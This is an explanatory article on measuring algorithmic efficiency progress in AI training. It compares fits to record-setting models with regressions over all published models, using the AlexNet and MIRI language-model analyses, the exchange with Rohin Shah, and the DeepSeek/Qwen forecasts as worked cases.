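# Estimating AI efficiency trends from record-setting models or from all published models

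## What is being estimated and why the choice of models matters

Algorithmic progress in artificial intelligence is the fall over time in the computation needed to train a model to a given level of performance. It comes from better algorithms, training data and training practice. Researchers usually state it as a yearly factor. At a factor of 3, a result that took 9 units of computation two years ago takes 1 unit now. Researchers calculate the factor from a dataset of published models that gives each model's release date, estimated training computation and some measure of performance. Developers differ greatly in how efficiently they use computation, so the result can change considerably depending on whether an analyst fits the trend to every model in the dataset or only to the most efficient ones.

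### Compute, performance and the curve between them

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). Developers often do not publish the number, so outsiders estimate it. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, describes two methods. The hardware-based method calculates compute from how many chips ran, how fast and for how long. The parameter-based method uses the size of the model and of its training data. For the usual kind of language model, compute is roughly six times the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) times the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data. A model with 7 billion parameters and 2 trillion tokens of training text therefore takes about 8.4 × 10^22 FLOP to train.

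Performance is harder to measure. For language models the most basic measure is the loss, the average error in predicting the next token of a text, so lower is better. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, used the loss on a few standard collections of text because researchers had been testing models on them for many years. Benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks, come closer to what users care about. But a benchmark separates two models only while neither scores near zero or near full marks, and models get close to full marks on most benchmarks within a few years or even months. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, got round this by placing 179 models on one capability scale. They fitted 1,324 scores on 38 benchmarks, assuming that a score follows an S-shaped curve in the difference between the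 model's capability and the benchmark's difficulty. The choice of measure affects what counts as progress. For example, training a finished language model to reason at length before it answers can raise its benchmark scores a lot, but the 2024 study of losses deliberately excluded such later-stage improvements.

For a fixed way of training, loss falls with compute along a smooth curve, the scaling law:

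L(C) = E + K / C^γ

Here C is training compute, L is the loss, E is the part of the loss that no amount of compute can remove, and K and γ are positive constants that researchers find by experiment. This law follows from a more detailed one, in which one part of the loss shrinks with more parameters and another with more data. Since compute is proportional to parameters times data, the best division of a compute budget between them makes both parts shrink as the same power of C. The exponent γ is small. If it were 0.15, halving the removable part of the loss would take about a hundred times the compute, which is why researchers in this field work on a logarithmic scale.

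A better training method has the same effect as more compute. In the formula, C becomes G × C, where G starts at 1 in some reference year and grows as methods improve. Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI models, calls G the "compute efficiency gain" and G × C "effective compute". (In its essay on the subject, Epoch AI prefers the term "software progress" to "algorithmic progress", because much of the gain may come from better data.) Reaching the same loss takes the same G × C, so the compute a developer needs falls by the same factor that G rises. If G grows by the same factor g every year, the logarithm of the required compute falls along a straight line, and the aim is to estimate the slope of that line.

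Assuming the same g for models of all sizes is convenient but probably wrong. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compared the transformer, the architecture of today's language models, with the LSTM, an older design. According to Epoch AI's report of the results, the transformer's advantage was 6.3 times at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times at 3 × 10^16. The paper attributes most of the measured progress between 2017 and 2023 to two changes whose benefit grows with scale, although that conclusion rests on extrapolating from small experiments to far larger models. If the benefit does depend on scale, any single yearly rate is an average over the scales at which people were training.

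### Units

Three ways of stating the same rate are common. The yearly factor g is the easiest to read. Its base-10 logarithm gives orders of magnitude (factors of ten) per year, which is the slope one reads off a chart. The halving time in months is 12 ln 2 / ln g. The table also includes the natural logarithm of g, which economists tend to use.

| Yearly factor g | Orders of magnitude a year | Natural logarithm of g | Halving time (months) |
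|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 0.30 | 0.69 | 12.0 |
| 3.0 | 0.48 | 1.10 | 7.6 |
| 3.2 | 0.50 | 1.15 | 7.2 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 2.30 | 3.6 |
| 16 | 1.20 | 2.77 | 3.0 |
| 60 | 1.78 | 4.09 | 2.0 |

Improvement factors multiply over time, which means their orders of magnitude add, so rates should be averaged on a logarithmic scale. For example, a 2-fold improvement one year and a 50-fold improvement the next make a 100-fold improvement over two years, equivalent to 10-fold a year. Averaging the logarithms gives this rate, whereas the plain average gives 26-fold.

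### Eight models with the same score

A hypothetical example isolates the effect of which models are chosen. In each of four years, two models come out on the same day, one from a developer with the best methods of the time and the other from an ordinary developer. All eight models reach the same score, and their compute figures contain no errors.

| Year | Efficient model (FLOP) | Ordinary model (FLOP) | Gap (orders of magnitude) |
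|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10^22.0 | 10^22.6 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 10^21.5 | 10^22.5 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 10^21.0 | 10^22.4 | 1.4 |
| 4 | 10^20.5 | 10^22.3 | 1.8 |

Each efficient model reaches the score with less compute than any model before it, and no ordinary model does. An analyst who keeps only the records finds that the required compute falls by 0.5 orders of magnitude a year, or 3.2 times. An analyst who fits a least-squares line to all eight models finds a fall of 0.3 orders of magnitude a year, or 2.0 times. Because every year contributes two models, that line has the same slope as a line through the yearly averages, which are 22.3, 22.0, 21.7 and 21.4. Between the first year and the fourth, the estimated fall in required compute is about 32-fold using only the records and about 8-fold using all eight models.

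The whole difference comes from the last column of the table. Each yearly average lies above the efficient model by half the gap. The gap grows by 0.4 a year, so the average falls 0.2 a year more slowly than the record, at 0.3 instead of 0.5. If the gap had stayed at 0.6, with the ordinary models at 10^22.6, 10^22.1, 10^21.6 and 10^21.1, the line through all eight models would sit 0.3 orders of magnitude above the record line but fall at the same 0.5 a year. Poor training, however common, does not slow the estimated trend as long as it stays equally common and equally poor. If the ordinary developers had been catching up with the best, the line through all models would have fallen faster than the record line.

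Both analysts' arithmetic is correct. The figure of 3.2 is the rate at which the lowest known compute needed to reach the score fell, and 2.0 is the rate for the average published model that reached it. Real data are harder to interpret, because nobody labels the models as efficient or ordinary, and a model that seems to have used little compute may only have a wrong compute figure.

### Frontiers, catch-up and the frontier of capability

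The efficient models in the example lie on the efficiency frontier, which is the least compute with which anyone has reached a given level of performance by a given date. Some authors call it the envelope or the Pareto frontier. A model that lowers it is a record-setting model. The capability frontier is the set of models with the highest performance at their release, whatever compute they used. The first model to reach a new level of performance is on both frontiers. It sets the efficiency record for that level even if its developer wasted compute, because there is no earlier model to compare it with.

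Ho, Denain and colleagues estimated a rate for each set of models from the same data. For models on the capability frontier, the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of about 6 per year. For the models with the highest "algorithmic quality" at each date, meaning those whose capability most exceeded what their compute would predict, it fell by a factor of about 9 per year. Both estimates have very wide uncertainty ranges.

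A parallel distinction is between catch-up progress and frontier progress. Catch-up progress is how fast the compute needed to match a capability falls after some model has reached it. Researchers can observe it fairly directly from scores, dates and compute. All eight models in the example have the same score, so both rates in the example measure catch-up progress. Frontier progress is the amount by which better algorithms raise the highest capability attainable with a given growth in compute. Measuring it properly would require knowing how far the old methods would have got with the new compute budgets, and researchers have rarely run that experiment.

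The usual substitute is to estimate algorithmic progress as a residual. Suppose that the best models improved in a year by as much as they would have with ten times the compute and unchanged methods, but compute grew only fourfold. The remaining factor of 2.5 is attributed to algorithmic progress. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) likens this to the way economists infer productivity from the growth that labour and capital leave unexplained, and argues that the simple version of the model is wrong, again because the gains have depended on scale. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) applied the method to time horizons, the length of task (in human working time) that a model completes half the time. It estimated algorithmic progress at about 3.5 times a year, with an interval from about 2 to 37.

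If better methods multiplied everyone's compute by G, catch-up progress and progress at the frontier would be equal. In practice they can differ. For example, a developer can train a small model on the outputs of a large one, which is called distillation. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, an early case that kept 97% of a larger model's capabilities with about 3% of that model's training compute. This is a large gain for catching up, but it doesn't help a developer who already has the best model and wants a better one, because there is no stronger model to learn from.

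### Three choices of models, and who needs the answer

Analysts have three main options. They can fit a trend to the record-setting models only, which stays close to the question of what the best methods make possible, but the result then depends on a handful of models. They can fit all models with usable data (the whole-sample estimate), which uses far more evidence but mixes good practice with bad. Or they can fit a line at a chosen percentile near the efficient edge of the data, so that neither the average model nor a single extreme one determines the slope. In the invented example, a line at the tenth percentile of compute coincides with the record line, but the two may not coincide in real, scattered data.

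The choice of models is separate from the choice of statistical method. One can fit a straight line to all models, for example, or a scaling law to only the record-setting ones. A fit to all published models gives about 3 times a year, while fits to record-setting models give 16 to 60 times. It is hard to say how much of this gap is due to the choice of models, because published estimates tend to differ in statistical method, period and measure of performance as well.

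Forecasters need the rate of efficiency progress because they multiply it by the growth of compute. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) estimates that training compute for the largest models grows about 5 times a year and efficiency 2 to 6 times, so effective compute would grow 10 to 30 times a year. The rate also affects whether AI research could speed itself up. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) simulated whether AI progress could keep accelerating with no growth in compute or human staff. It did in 49% of his runs, including 85% of those with the fastest fifth of efficiency progress and none of those with the slowest fifth. He found that knowing this rate would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than all his other inputs together. His model depends on the efficiency of running AI systems, but he relies partly on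 estimates from training because he lacks better data.

Regulators also need the estimate, because a compute threshold written into law becomes outdated as training methods improve. Under Article 51 of the European Union's AI Act, as reproduced in *AI Act Documents*, the law presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The same article directs the European Commission to amend the threshold when necessary, and names algorithmic improvements among the reasons. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April 2026 that experts and EU governments had urged an update and that the Commission had not committed to one. Barnett (2026) argues in *The Closing Window* that under a stricter regime, which forbids training above a threshold, governments would have to keep lowering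 the threshold as better methods made dangerous models trainable below it, and would eventually have to monitor very small clusters of chips. If training efficiency triples each year, a capability that first took 10^25 FLOP needs only 10^24 after about 25 months. If efficiency improves 60-fold each year, the same reduction takes less than seven months. The average developer's efficiency hardly matters for this purpose, because a threshold stops working as soon as one developer can reach the capability with less compute than the threshold.

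## The case for fitting record-setting models only

A regulator who sets a compute threshold needs to know the least compute needed to reach a capability and how fast that minimum falls. Analysts who fit only record-setting models argue that their method measures both directly, and that models which used more compute for the same capability add nothing to the estimate.

The argument for fitting only record-setting models can be stated as an inequality. Let R(t) be the least compute needed to reach a fixed score with the best methods known at date t. R(t) can't be observed directly, but if a model released by date t reached the score with compute C, then R(t) ≤ C. The smallest such C gives the tightest bound. A model that used ten times as much compute to reach the same score also gives a true bound, but a looser one that adds no information about R(t). A line fitted to both models estimates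 how much compute developers typically use, not R(t).

The method also needs no scaling law. Fitting all published models means comparing models with different scores, which requires an equation for how much compute a given gain in score is worth. When the score is held fixed, dates and compute figures are enough. The best-known recent use of the method is *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. The piece favours intuitive methods over complicated modelling wherever they are available, and cites the main calculation in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* as a warning. The result of that calculation depends heavily on one coefficient, the gain in capability per unit of log compute, which Ho, Denain and colleagues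 had to estimate from only 12 models in three generations of Meta's Llama family.

However, the inequality constrains the level of R, not the slope being estimated. The record line has the right slope only if the gap between the record and R stays roughly constant, just as a line through all models has the right slope only if the average gap stays constant. If the first model to reach a score wasted compute, the record starts far above R, and part of its later fall comes from removing that waste. If developers stop trying to reach that score with less compute, the record stays flat while R keeps falling.

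### The running minimum

The calculation starts from a table of models with release dates, training compute and scores.

1. Fix a threshold score s and keep only the models that score at least s.
2. Sort them by release date.
3. Go through the list in order and keep a model only if it used less compute than every model before it. The first model always stays.
4. Fit a straight line to the base-10 logarithm of compute against date in years, using only the models kept. If the line falls by b a year, the yearly efficiency gain is g = 10^b.
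5. Repeat for other thresholds.
6. Combine the values of b into one rate, with a mean or a median.

Step 3 produces a running minimum, the smallest compute among models that scored at least s and came out by a given date. A running minimum can never rise, so the method cannot show efficiency getting worse. Records also occur in data with no trend. The expected number of records among n models in random order is 1 + 1/2 + ... + 1/n, which is about 4.5 for 51 models. A falling line through four or five records is therefore weak evidence of progress on its own.

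A model that scores far above the threshold enters the fit with its full training compute, even though its developer could have stopped training earlier and still passed. Because the line is fitted only to records, the time since the last record does not affect the slope.

One can also turn the method round and hold compute fixed. The analyst picks a budget, keeps the models that used no more than that, and tracks the best score so far. A loose example is a pair of models from the Chinese company Alibaba, each with 27 billion parameters. According to a comment in anana_'s forum thread *Qwen3.8 27B scores 52 on Artificial Analysis*, the earlier of the two, Qwen3.6 27B, scored 38 on a widely used index. Willison (2026), in *Qwen 3.8 27B scores 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*, noted that the newer one came within a point of a DeepSeek model with 1.7 trillion parameters. (Equal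 size is not quite equal compute, because the amount of training text may differ.)

This version measures progress in points, and converting points into compute requires the scaling law that the record method was supposed to avoid. Suppose the best score at a fixed budget rises by 12 points a year. If ten times the compute would have raised the score by 10 points with unchanged methods, the yearly rise is equivalent to using 10^(12/10), or about 16, times the compute. If it would have raised the score by 20 points, the same rise is equivalent to using only about 4 times the compute.

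### AlexNet-level accuracy from 2012 to 2019

Hernandez and Brown (2020) at OpenAI applied the method to image recognition in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*. Their threshold was the accuracy of AlexNet, the 2012 network that set off the wave of interest in neural networks. AlexNet's five best guesses included the right label 79.1% of the time on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled pictures.

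They did not rely on published compute figures. They took open-source re-implementations of later networks and trained most of them under nearly the same settings, while the makers of EfficientNet supplied that network's training cost. For each network they multiplied the operations per image by the number of images in one pass through the data and by the number of passes needed to match AlexNet. Counting therefore stopped at the threshold, and no network paid for accuracy beyond it. Six networks held the record at some point:

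| Network | Reduction in total compute | Reduction in passes | Reduction in operations per pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| GoogLeNet | 4.3 | 11 | 0.38 |
| MobileNet v1 | 11 | 8.2 | 1.35 |
| ShuffleNet v1 | 21 | 3.8 | 5.5 |
| ShuffleNet v2 | 25 | 4.5 | 5.5 |
| EfficientNet-b0 | 44 | 22 | 2.0 |

By 2019, reaching AlexNet's accuracy took 44 times less compute than in 2012. The compute needed halved every 16 months, which is an efficiency gain of about 1.7 times a year.

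The best concrete support for leaving out models that set no record is that part of their excess compute comes from their designers pursuing other goals. VGG-11 reached a higher final accuracy than AlexNet but needed more compute at every level of accuracy along the way. On a chart of compute for AlexNet-level accuracy it looks like a step backwards, though its designers were not trying to reach that level with little compute. ResNet-50 was too big for the task, and became 2.1 times as efficient when Hernandez and Brown shrank it to a more suitable size.

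The study also shows how much records can depend on training choices. A smoother schedule for reducing the learning rate (the size of the training steps) often improved a network's measured efficiency by 2 to 4 times, with no meaningful difference in final accuracy. AlexNet came within a fraction of a percentage point of its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the training data. Hernandez and Brown calculated that if training had stopped there, the headline efficiency gain would have been 30 times instead of 44.

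An error in one record's compute hardly affects the trend when the records are seven years apart. If a line is drawn through two records T years apart and the compute for one is wrong by a factor of e, the yearly rate is wrong by a factor of e^(1/T). Over seven years, reducing the total efficiency gain from 44-fold to 30-fold lowers the yearly rate from a factor of about 1.7 to 1.6. If the records were half a year apart, the same error would change the yearly rate by more than a factor of 2.

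The choice of threshold made little difference in this case. At ResNet-50's higher accuracy, the halving time was 17 months. The choice of task mattered much more. The compute needed for a given quality of machine translation fell 61-fold in three years. Hernandez and Brown thought the 44-fold figure might be a severe underestimate even for images, because no earlier system had reached AlexNet's accuracy, so the method leaves out AlexNet's own efficiency gain.

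### Language models from 2023 to 2025

Retraining every large language model to a common score would be too expensive, so MIRI used published figures. It took training compute from Epoch AI's database, and the main analysis used only estimates marked "confident" or "likely". It took scores from the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. The index was then a plain average of ten benchmarks. A few wrong compute records had pushed an early version of the result to about 200 times a year. After correcting them, MIRI set a threshold every five points and ran the procedure on each.

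Distilled models stayed in the sample because the author counts their savings as real catch-up progress. Ho, Denain and colleagues had excluded known distilled models from their main calculation.

The last column of the results table below shows how far the slope moves when any one record is left out. The running minimum was recalculated after each deletion, because a model that did not beat the deleted record may now count as a record.

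| Threshold | Models at or above it | Records | First and last record | Slope (orders of magnitude a year) | Yearly factor | Weight | Slope with one record left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 80 | 7 | Mar 2023 – Aug 2025 | 1.20 | 16 | 5 | 0.96 to 1.35 |
| 10 | 67 | 3 | Mar 2023 – Apr 2024 | 1.85 | 70 | 5 | 0.06 to 7.01 |
| 15 | 57 | 6 | Mar 2023 – Jul 2025 | 1.04 | 11 | 8 | 0.90 to 1.10 |
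| 20 | 51 | 8 | Mar 2023 – Jul 2025 | 0.93 | 8.6 | 9 | 0.89 to 1.52 |
| 25 | 39 | 7 | Jul 2024 – Jul 2025 | 2.32 | 210 | 9 | 1.70 to 2.50 |
| 30 | 31 | 5 | Dec 2024 – Sep 2025 | 1.22 | 17 | 8 | 1.13 to 1.41 |
| 35 | 30 | 5 | Jan 2025 – Sep 2025 | 1.41 | 26 | 8 | 1.33 to 3.98 |
| 40 | 22 | 6 | Jan 2025 – Sep 2025 | 1.22 | 17 | 8 | 0.93 to 4.22 |
| 45 | 15 | 6 | Feb 2025 – Sep 2025 | 4.48 | 30,000 | 8 | 3.52 to 5.32 |
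| 50 | 10 | 2 | Aug 2025 – Sep 2025 | 0.32 | 2.1 | 0 | – |
| 55 | 6 | 2 | Aug 2025 – Sep 2025 | 1.05 | 11 | 0 | – |
| 60 | 3 | 2 | Aug 2025 – Sep 2025 | 0.75 | 5.7 | 0 | – |
| 65 | 2 | 1 | Sep 2025 | – | – | 0 | – |

The author averaged the slopes using subjective weights and got 1.76 orders of magnitude a year, or a factor of 57, which is rounded to 60 in the title. The author also took the unweighted median, which is 1.21 orders of magnitude a year, or a factor of 16.

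The higher figure depends largely on one row, the threshold at 45. Without it, the weighted mean of the remaining slopes drops to about 25 times a year. Without the threshold at 25 as well, the mean is about 17, close to the median. The 30,000 at threshold 45 is also extrapolated from less than seven months, during which the fitted line falls by a factor of roughly 300.

The rows are also not independent of one another. The four lowest thresholds all start with GPT-4, which scored 21.5 and was the first model in the data to pass any of them (weaker models from before 2023 are mostly missing). The compute used to reach a score of 21.5 is therefore treated as the starting compute for a score of 5. The thresholds from 30 to 50 all end on the same day in September 2025.

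At threshold 10, ignoring the time since the last record makes the estimated decline much faster. The line falls about 110-fold in the thirteen months to the last record, in April 2024, which gives the rate of 70 times a year. By December 2025, when MIRI last updated the data, almost twenty months had passed without a new record. Spread over the whole period, the same fall would be 5 or 6 times a year.

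The threshold 20 row is probably the most trustworthy. It has the most records, covers 28 months, and starts with a model that barely passed the threshold. Its eight records are about two standard deviations more than would be expected from 51 models in random order. The estimated rate is a factor of 8.6 per year, and leaving out one record gives rates between roughly 8 and 33. That is well above the factor of 3 per year from the fit to all published models, and well below 60.

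The weighted mean was 47 and the median was 13 when only "confident" compute estimates were included. Including every model with an estimate raised them to 55 and 70, so the median is not always the cautious choice. The median rose because Grok 4, an xAI model that used an enormous amount of compute, became the first record at the highest thresholds and produced slopes of 8 to 16 orders of magnitude a year. Those thresholds had no weight in the mean.

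As a check, the author compared two Alibaba models. Qwen2.5-72B took about 8.6 × 10^24 FLOP to train. Qwen3-30B-A3B, released about seven and a half months later, took about 7.8 × 10^23 and scored higher. At a rate of 57-fold a year, an elevenfold fall in compute would take 7.1 months, so the pair fits the trend closely. The author worked out both compute figures by hand, so the check helps guard against errors in the database. It doesn't show whether record-setting models are representative, because the author chose the two models partly for being near the efficiency frontier when they came out.

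### Rohin Shah's objection

The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah objected in the comments that the results depended heavily on two models, Meta's Llama 3.1-405B and xAI's Grok 3. He wrote that people in the field widely believe their developers used large amounts of compute to make up for inefficient methods, so later models that match them will make progress look very fast. He expected that without these two models the method would give about the same rate as earlier work, and he suggested reporting separate rates for catching up with Grok or Llama and for catching up with GPT, Claude or Gemini. He also thought the spread of the results was a warning, since the method cannot return a factor below 1 and had returned factors from 1.15 to more than 10^16 across the different filters.

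Grok 3 set the first record at threshold 45, and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the same threshold about a week later with far less compute, by Epoch AI's estimate. The post concedes that algorithms did not improve by an order of magnitude in that week. The gap is another example of a difference in the models' levels of efficiency rather than in the rate at which efficiency improves.

But Shah's specific claim was wrong. Llama 3.1-405B sets a record only at threshold 25, and it is not the most influential model there. Grok 3 matters at threshold 45, but without it the slope is still 3.5 orders of magnitude a year. The slopes at 30, 35 and 40 are steep although neither model sets a record at those thresholds. When the author reran the analysis without the two models, the weighted mean was 44 times a year and the median 16, as before.

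Shah withdrew the claim. He said that Llama's threshold had another influential record, the very small EXAONE 4.0 (1.2 billion parameters), which he could not explain. He also said that a fall from 1.76 to 1.64 orders of magnitude was a lot for what was probably the effect of Grok 3 alone. The table supports this, since lowering the slope at threshold 45 from 4.48 to 3.52 takes 0.11 off the weighted mean, which is nearly all of the change.

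The leave-one-out test refuted his particular claim but gives some further support to his general worry. At thresholds 35 and 40, removing one record can raise the slope to about 4 orders of magnitude a year, probably because both lines start with a model from January 2025 and without it Grok 3 becomes the first record, as it is at 45. The slopes at 35 and 40 look moderate only because an efficient model happened to pass those thresholds a few weeks before Grok 3 did. The author read the same test more favourably, since at most thresholds even the lowest slope stays near or above 0.9. At threshold 10, which has only three records, the slope ranges from 0.06 to 7.0, or a factor of between 1.15 and 10 million a year.

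By the end of the exchange, Shah agreed that a factor of 3 a year is too low for catch-up progress. He called a yearly fall of 16 to 26 times in the training compute needed to reach a benchmark score reasonable, "maybe slightly high", but still thought the method overstates the underlying progress. Developers increasingly train with particular benchmarks in mind, and test questions leak into training data. Newer models are also more likely to reason at length before answering, which saves training compute but uses more compute when the model runs.

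The author accepted the first two points but not the third, arguing that a new technique that raises scores is algorithmic progress, just as the transformer was. Shah replied that training compute used to be a fair proxy for total cost but no longer is. The two Qwen models illustrate the trade-off between training compute and running cost. The smaller one generated about 60 million tokens to complete the index, while the larger one generated 8.5 million. At the prices the author thought most realistic, the smaller model cost about $38 to run and the larger one $3.40. The author considered such sums too small to stop anyone with dangerous intentions. That may be right for someone who needs one answer, but the expense may matter more to a company that runs the model all day.

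The author's overall estimate, which also took other research into account, was 20 times a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

### Two forecasts for September 2026

Both men of the exchange put numbers on what they expected, starting from DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, an open-weights model (one that anybody can download) from the Chinese company DeepSeek. It came out on 29 September 2025. MIRI's data gave it 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP and a score of 65.9. The forecasts were for the least compute with which any model would have scored 65 by 29 September 2026:

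| | Central forecast (FLOP) | 80% interval (FLOP) | Implied fall in one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | 1.9 × 10^23 | 1.9 × 10^22 to 1.9 × 10^24 | 20 times |
| Shah | 3 × 10^23 | 6 × 10^22 to 1 × 10^24 | 12.7 times |

Nobody can settle the forecasts as written, because Artificial Analysis replaced the index. The top score fell from 73 to 50 with version 4.0, according to The Decoder's *New Artificial Analysis benchmark shows OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google locked in a*. When Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced version 4.1 in June, the best model of any size scored 60. The score of one small model, Qwen3.6 35B A3B, fell as the index changed. It scored 43 on version 4.0 according to the model host Doubleword's *Qwen3.6-35B-A3B*, 32 on version 4.1.1 in Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.6 35B A3B vs MiMo-V2-Flash*, and 19 on version 4.3 in Artificial Analysis' *DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731 vs Qwen3.6 35B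 A3B*.

The starting point also looks wrong. LLMBase's *V3.2 Exp (Reasoning)* lists the model's results on the ten benchmarks of the old index, which average 57.1. A score of about 66 belonged to its successor, DeepSeek V3.2, which Artificial Analysis' *DeepSeek V3.2* dates to 1 December 2025, shortly before MIRI last updated its data. The author probably attached the later model's score to the earlier one. The error hardly affects the headline rates, because the thresholds at 60 and 65 had no weight in the mean and the median would barely move. But it means the test for a score of 65 is whether a cheaper model has matched DeepSeek V3.2.

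By spring 2026, Qwen3.6 35B A3B had at least matched DeepSeek V3.2. It scored 43 on version 4.0 of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, while DeepSeek V3.2 scored at most 42, the highest score of any open-weights model in early 2026. Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.6 35B A3B* dates the Qwen model's release to 16 April 2026. Both models use only some of their parameters to process each token, and only these active parameters count towards training compute. DeepSeek V3.2 has 37 billion active parameters and the Qwen model has 3 billion.

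Its training compute is then 6 × 3 × 10^9 times the number of training tokens. MIRI's central forecast would correspond to about 11 trillion tokens and Shah's to about 17 trillion. Alibaba seems to train small models on more tokens than that. MIRI's figure for Qwen3-30B-A3B, which has about as many active parameters, was 7.8 × 10^23 FLOP. If the newer model took a similar amount, its compute is inside both intervals, about 4 times above MIRI's central forecast and 2.6 times above Shah's. A model trained with even less compute may have passed before the deadline, but the obvious candidates did not. Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.5 small models* (2026) gives the 9-billion-parameter model 32 and the 4-billion-parameter model 27 on version 4.0.

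The Epoch Capabilities Index, which grew out of the Rosetta Stone work, gives a similar result for the model that the forecasts named. Epoch AI's *DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp* page lists a score of 144. Epoch AI's *Qwen 3.5 Flash (hosted 35B-A3B)* page lists the same score for another Alibaba model with 3 billion active parameters, released on 25 February 2026.

Under the same assumption about its training, the required compute fell about fivefold in five months. A line between those two records gives a rate of nearly 50-fold a year, close to MIRI's headline estimate. If no model matched the score with even less compute before 29 September, the fall over the full year was only fivefold, much nearer to the old estimate of threefold a year.

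## The case for fitting all published models

In the DeepSeek example, the yearly rate is either fivefold or nearly fifty-fold, depending on two models and the end date. Researchers who fit all published models think an estimate should not depend on so few points. Anson Ho, a co-author of the 2024 study of losses, gives a more extreme case in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026). GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used about a fifth of the training compute. At that rate, the compute needed for the same performance would fall by a factor of 5^12, or about 240 million, in a year.

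In a regression on all published models, an error in one model's figures changes the result only slightly, because errors in opposite directions largely cancel. The scatter around the fitted curve also gives an uncertainty interval, whereas five records are too few to give a credible one. The regression estimates the effects of compute and date together, so it can use models with different scores.

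Fitting all published models can make the estimated trend much more precise. Suppose log compute has errors with a standard deviation of s orders of magnitude, and n models are spread evenly over T years. The standard error of the yearly slope is then about s√12 / (T√n). With s = 0.5, six models over two years give a standard error of 0.35 orders of magnitude a year, so the 95% interval runs from about a fifth of the estimated yearly factor to about five times it. With 200 models over ten years, the standard error is 0.012. Real regressions are much less precise than this, for reasons given below.

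Fitting many models helps average out the noise in language-model losses, which can be large. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues took their losses from published perplexities (perplexity is e^L, where L is the loss), and estimated that a year of algorithmic progress lowers perplexity by about 10%. Splitting text into word fragments instead of whole words lowered it by about 30% in one older model, with nothing else changed. Adding Wikipedia and other high-quality text to another model's training data cut its perplexity on a benchmark made from Wikipedia articles from 8.27 to 5.59. Either change looks like more than three years of progress, which could ruin a comparison between two records but would matter much less among 200 models. However, averaging only cancels errors that have no trend. If researchers gradually moved to more favourable ways of testing, that would show up as progress in the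 regression.

### A regression with a date term

The simplest version is

P = a + b log C + c t + error

where P is performance, C is training compute and t is the date in years. The coefficient b is the gain from compute among models of the same date, and c is the yearly gain among models with the same compute. For performance to stay constant over a year, log C has to fall by c/b, so log g = c/b. This is the same conversion of points into compute that the fixed-budget version of the record method needs.

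Because the rate is a ratio, an analyst who underestimates the gain from compute will overestimate algorithmic progress. The two are hard to separate because developers improved their methods and increased their budgets at the same time. If log compute and date had a correlation of 0.9, the standard error of c would be about 2.3 times as large as with no correlation.

The approach comes from image recognition. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) uses a dataset of 124 models tested on ImageNet. Its formula for accuracy multiplies two S-shaped curves, one in log compute and one in the log of the number of training images, each with its own date term. Because the curves are multiplied, even unlimited compute can't make up for too few images. The compute coefficient was 0.154 and its date coefficient 0.159 (in natural logarithms), so the compute needed for a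 given accuracy halved every ln 2 × 0.154 / 0.159 years, or 8 months. Averaged over resampled datasets, the halving time was 8.95 months, with a 95% interval from 3.55 to 25.40. This is equivalent to a factor of 2.5 per year, with an interval from 1.4 to 10.

This is faster than the 16-month halving time that Hernandez and Brown got from records on the same kind of task. So including models that set no record does not always make estimated progress slower, although the two studies also differ in data and method. Erdil and Besiroglu attribute the gap mainly to Hernandez and Brown's low accuracy threshold. An easy target makes progress look slow because early networks could reach it with a moderate increase in compute. With a hard target, early networks would have needed almost unlimited compute, so nearly all of the improvement looks algorithmic. In Erdil and Besiroglu's fitted formula, the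 halving time is 7.7 months at 60% accuracy, 6.7 months at 80% and 0.67 months at 88%.

The objection to fixed thresholds is sound in principle, but those figures are the formula's predictions rather than observations, and about two-thirds of the change comes between 84% and 88% accuracy. Hernandez and Brown found almost no difference between their two thresholds. Erdil and Besiroglu also suggest that re-implemented networks benefit from newer software libraries, which hides some of the progress. This explanation is less convincing, because a library that runs the same operations faster does not reduce their number.

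They assumed a constant rate of progress because they had too little data. Estimating a separate efficiency level for each year would have been less biased, but most of their models were recent, so the estimates for early years would have been too erratic to use. They warn against reading the result as evidence that the pace was constant.

### Separate terms for parameters and data

Ho and colleagues applied the approach to language models published between 2012 and 2023. They started from a scaling law with separate terms for the number of parameters N and the number of tokens in the training data D:

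L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

Better methods make a model behave as if it had more parameters or more data. Ho and colleagues assumed that both effects grow exponentially with the publication date Y, counted from a reference year Y0:

N_eff = N × e^(r_N (Y − Y0))

D_eff = D × e^(r_D (Y − Y0))

Putting these into the scaling law gives

L = E + (A / N^α) × e^(−α r_N (Y − Y0)) + (B / D^β) × e^(−β r_D (Y − Y0))

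The regression estimates the exponents α and β and the two date coefficients, α r_N and β r_D. Dividing each date coefficient by its exponent gives the growth rates r_N and r_D.

A developer working one year later can divide N by e^(r_N) and D by e^(r_D) and still get the same loss. Compute is about 6ND, so the required compute falls by the product of the two factors:

g = e^(r_N + r_D)

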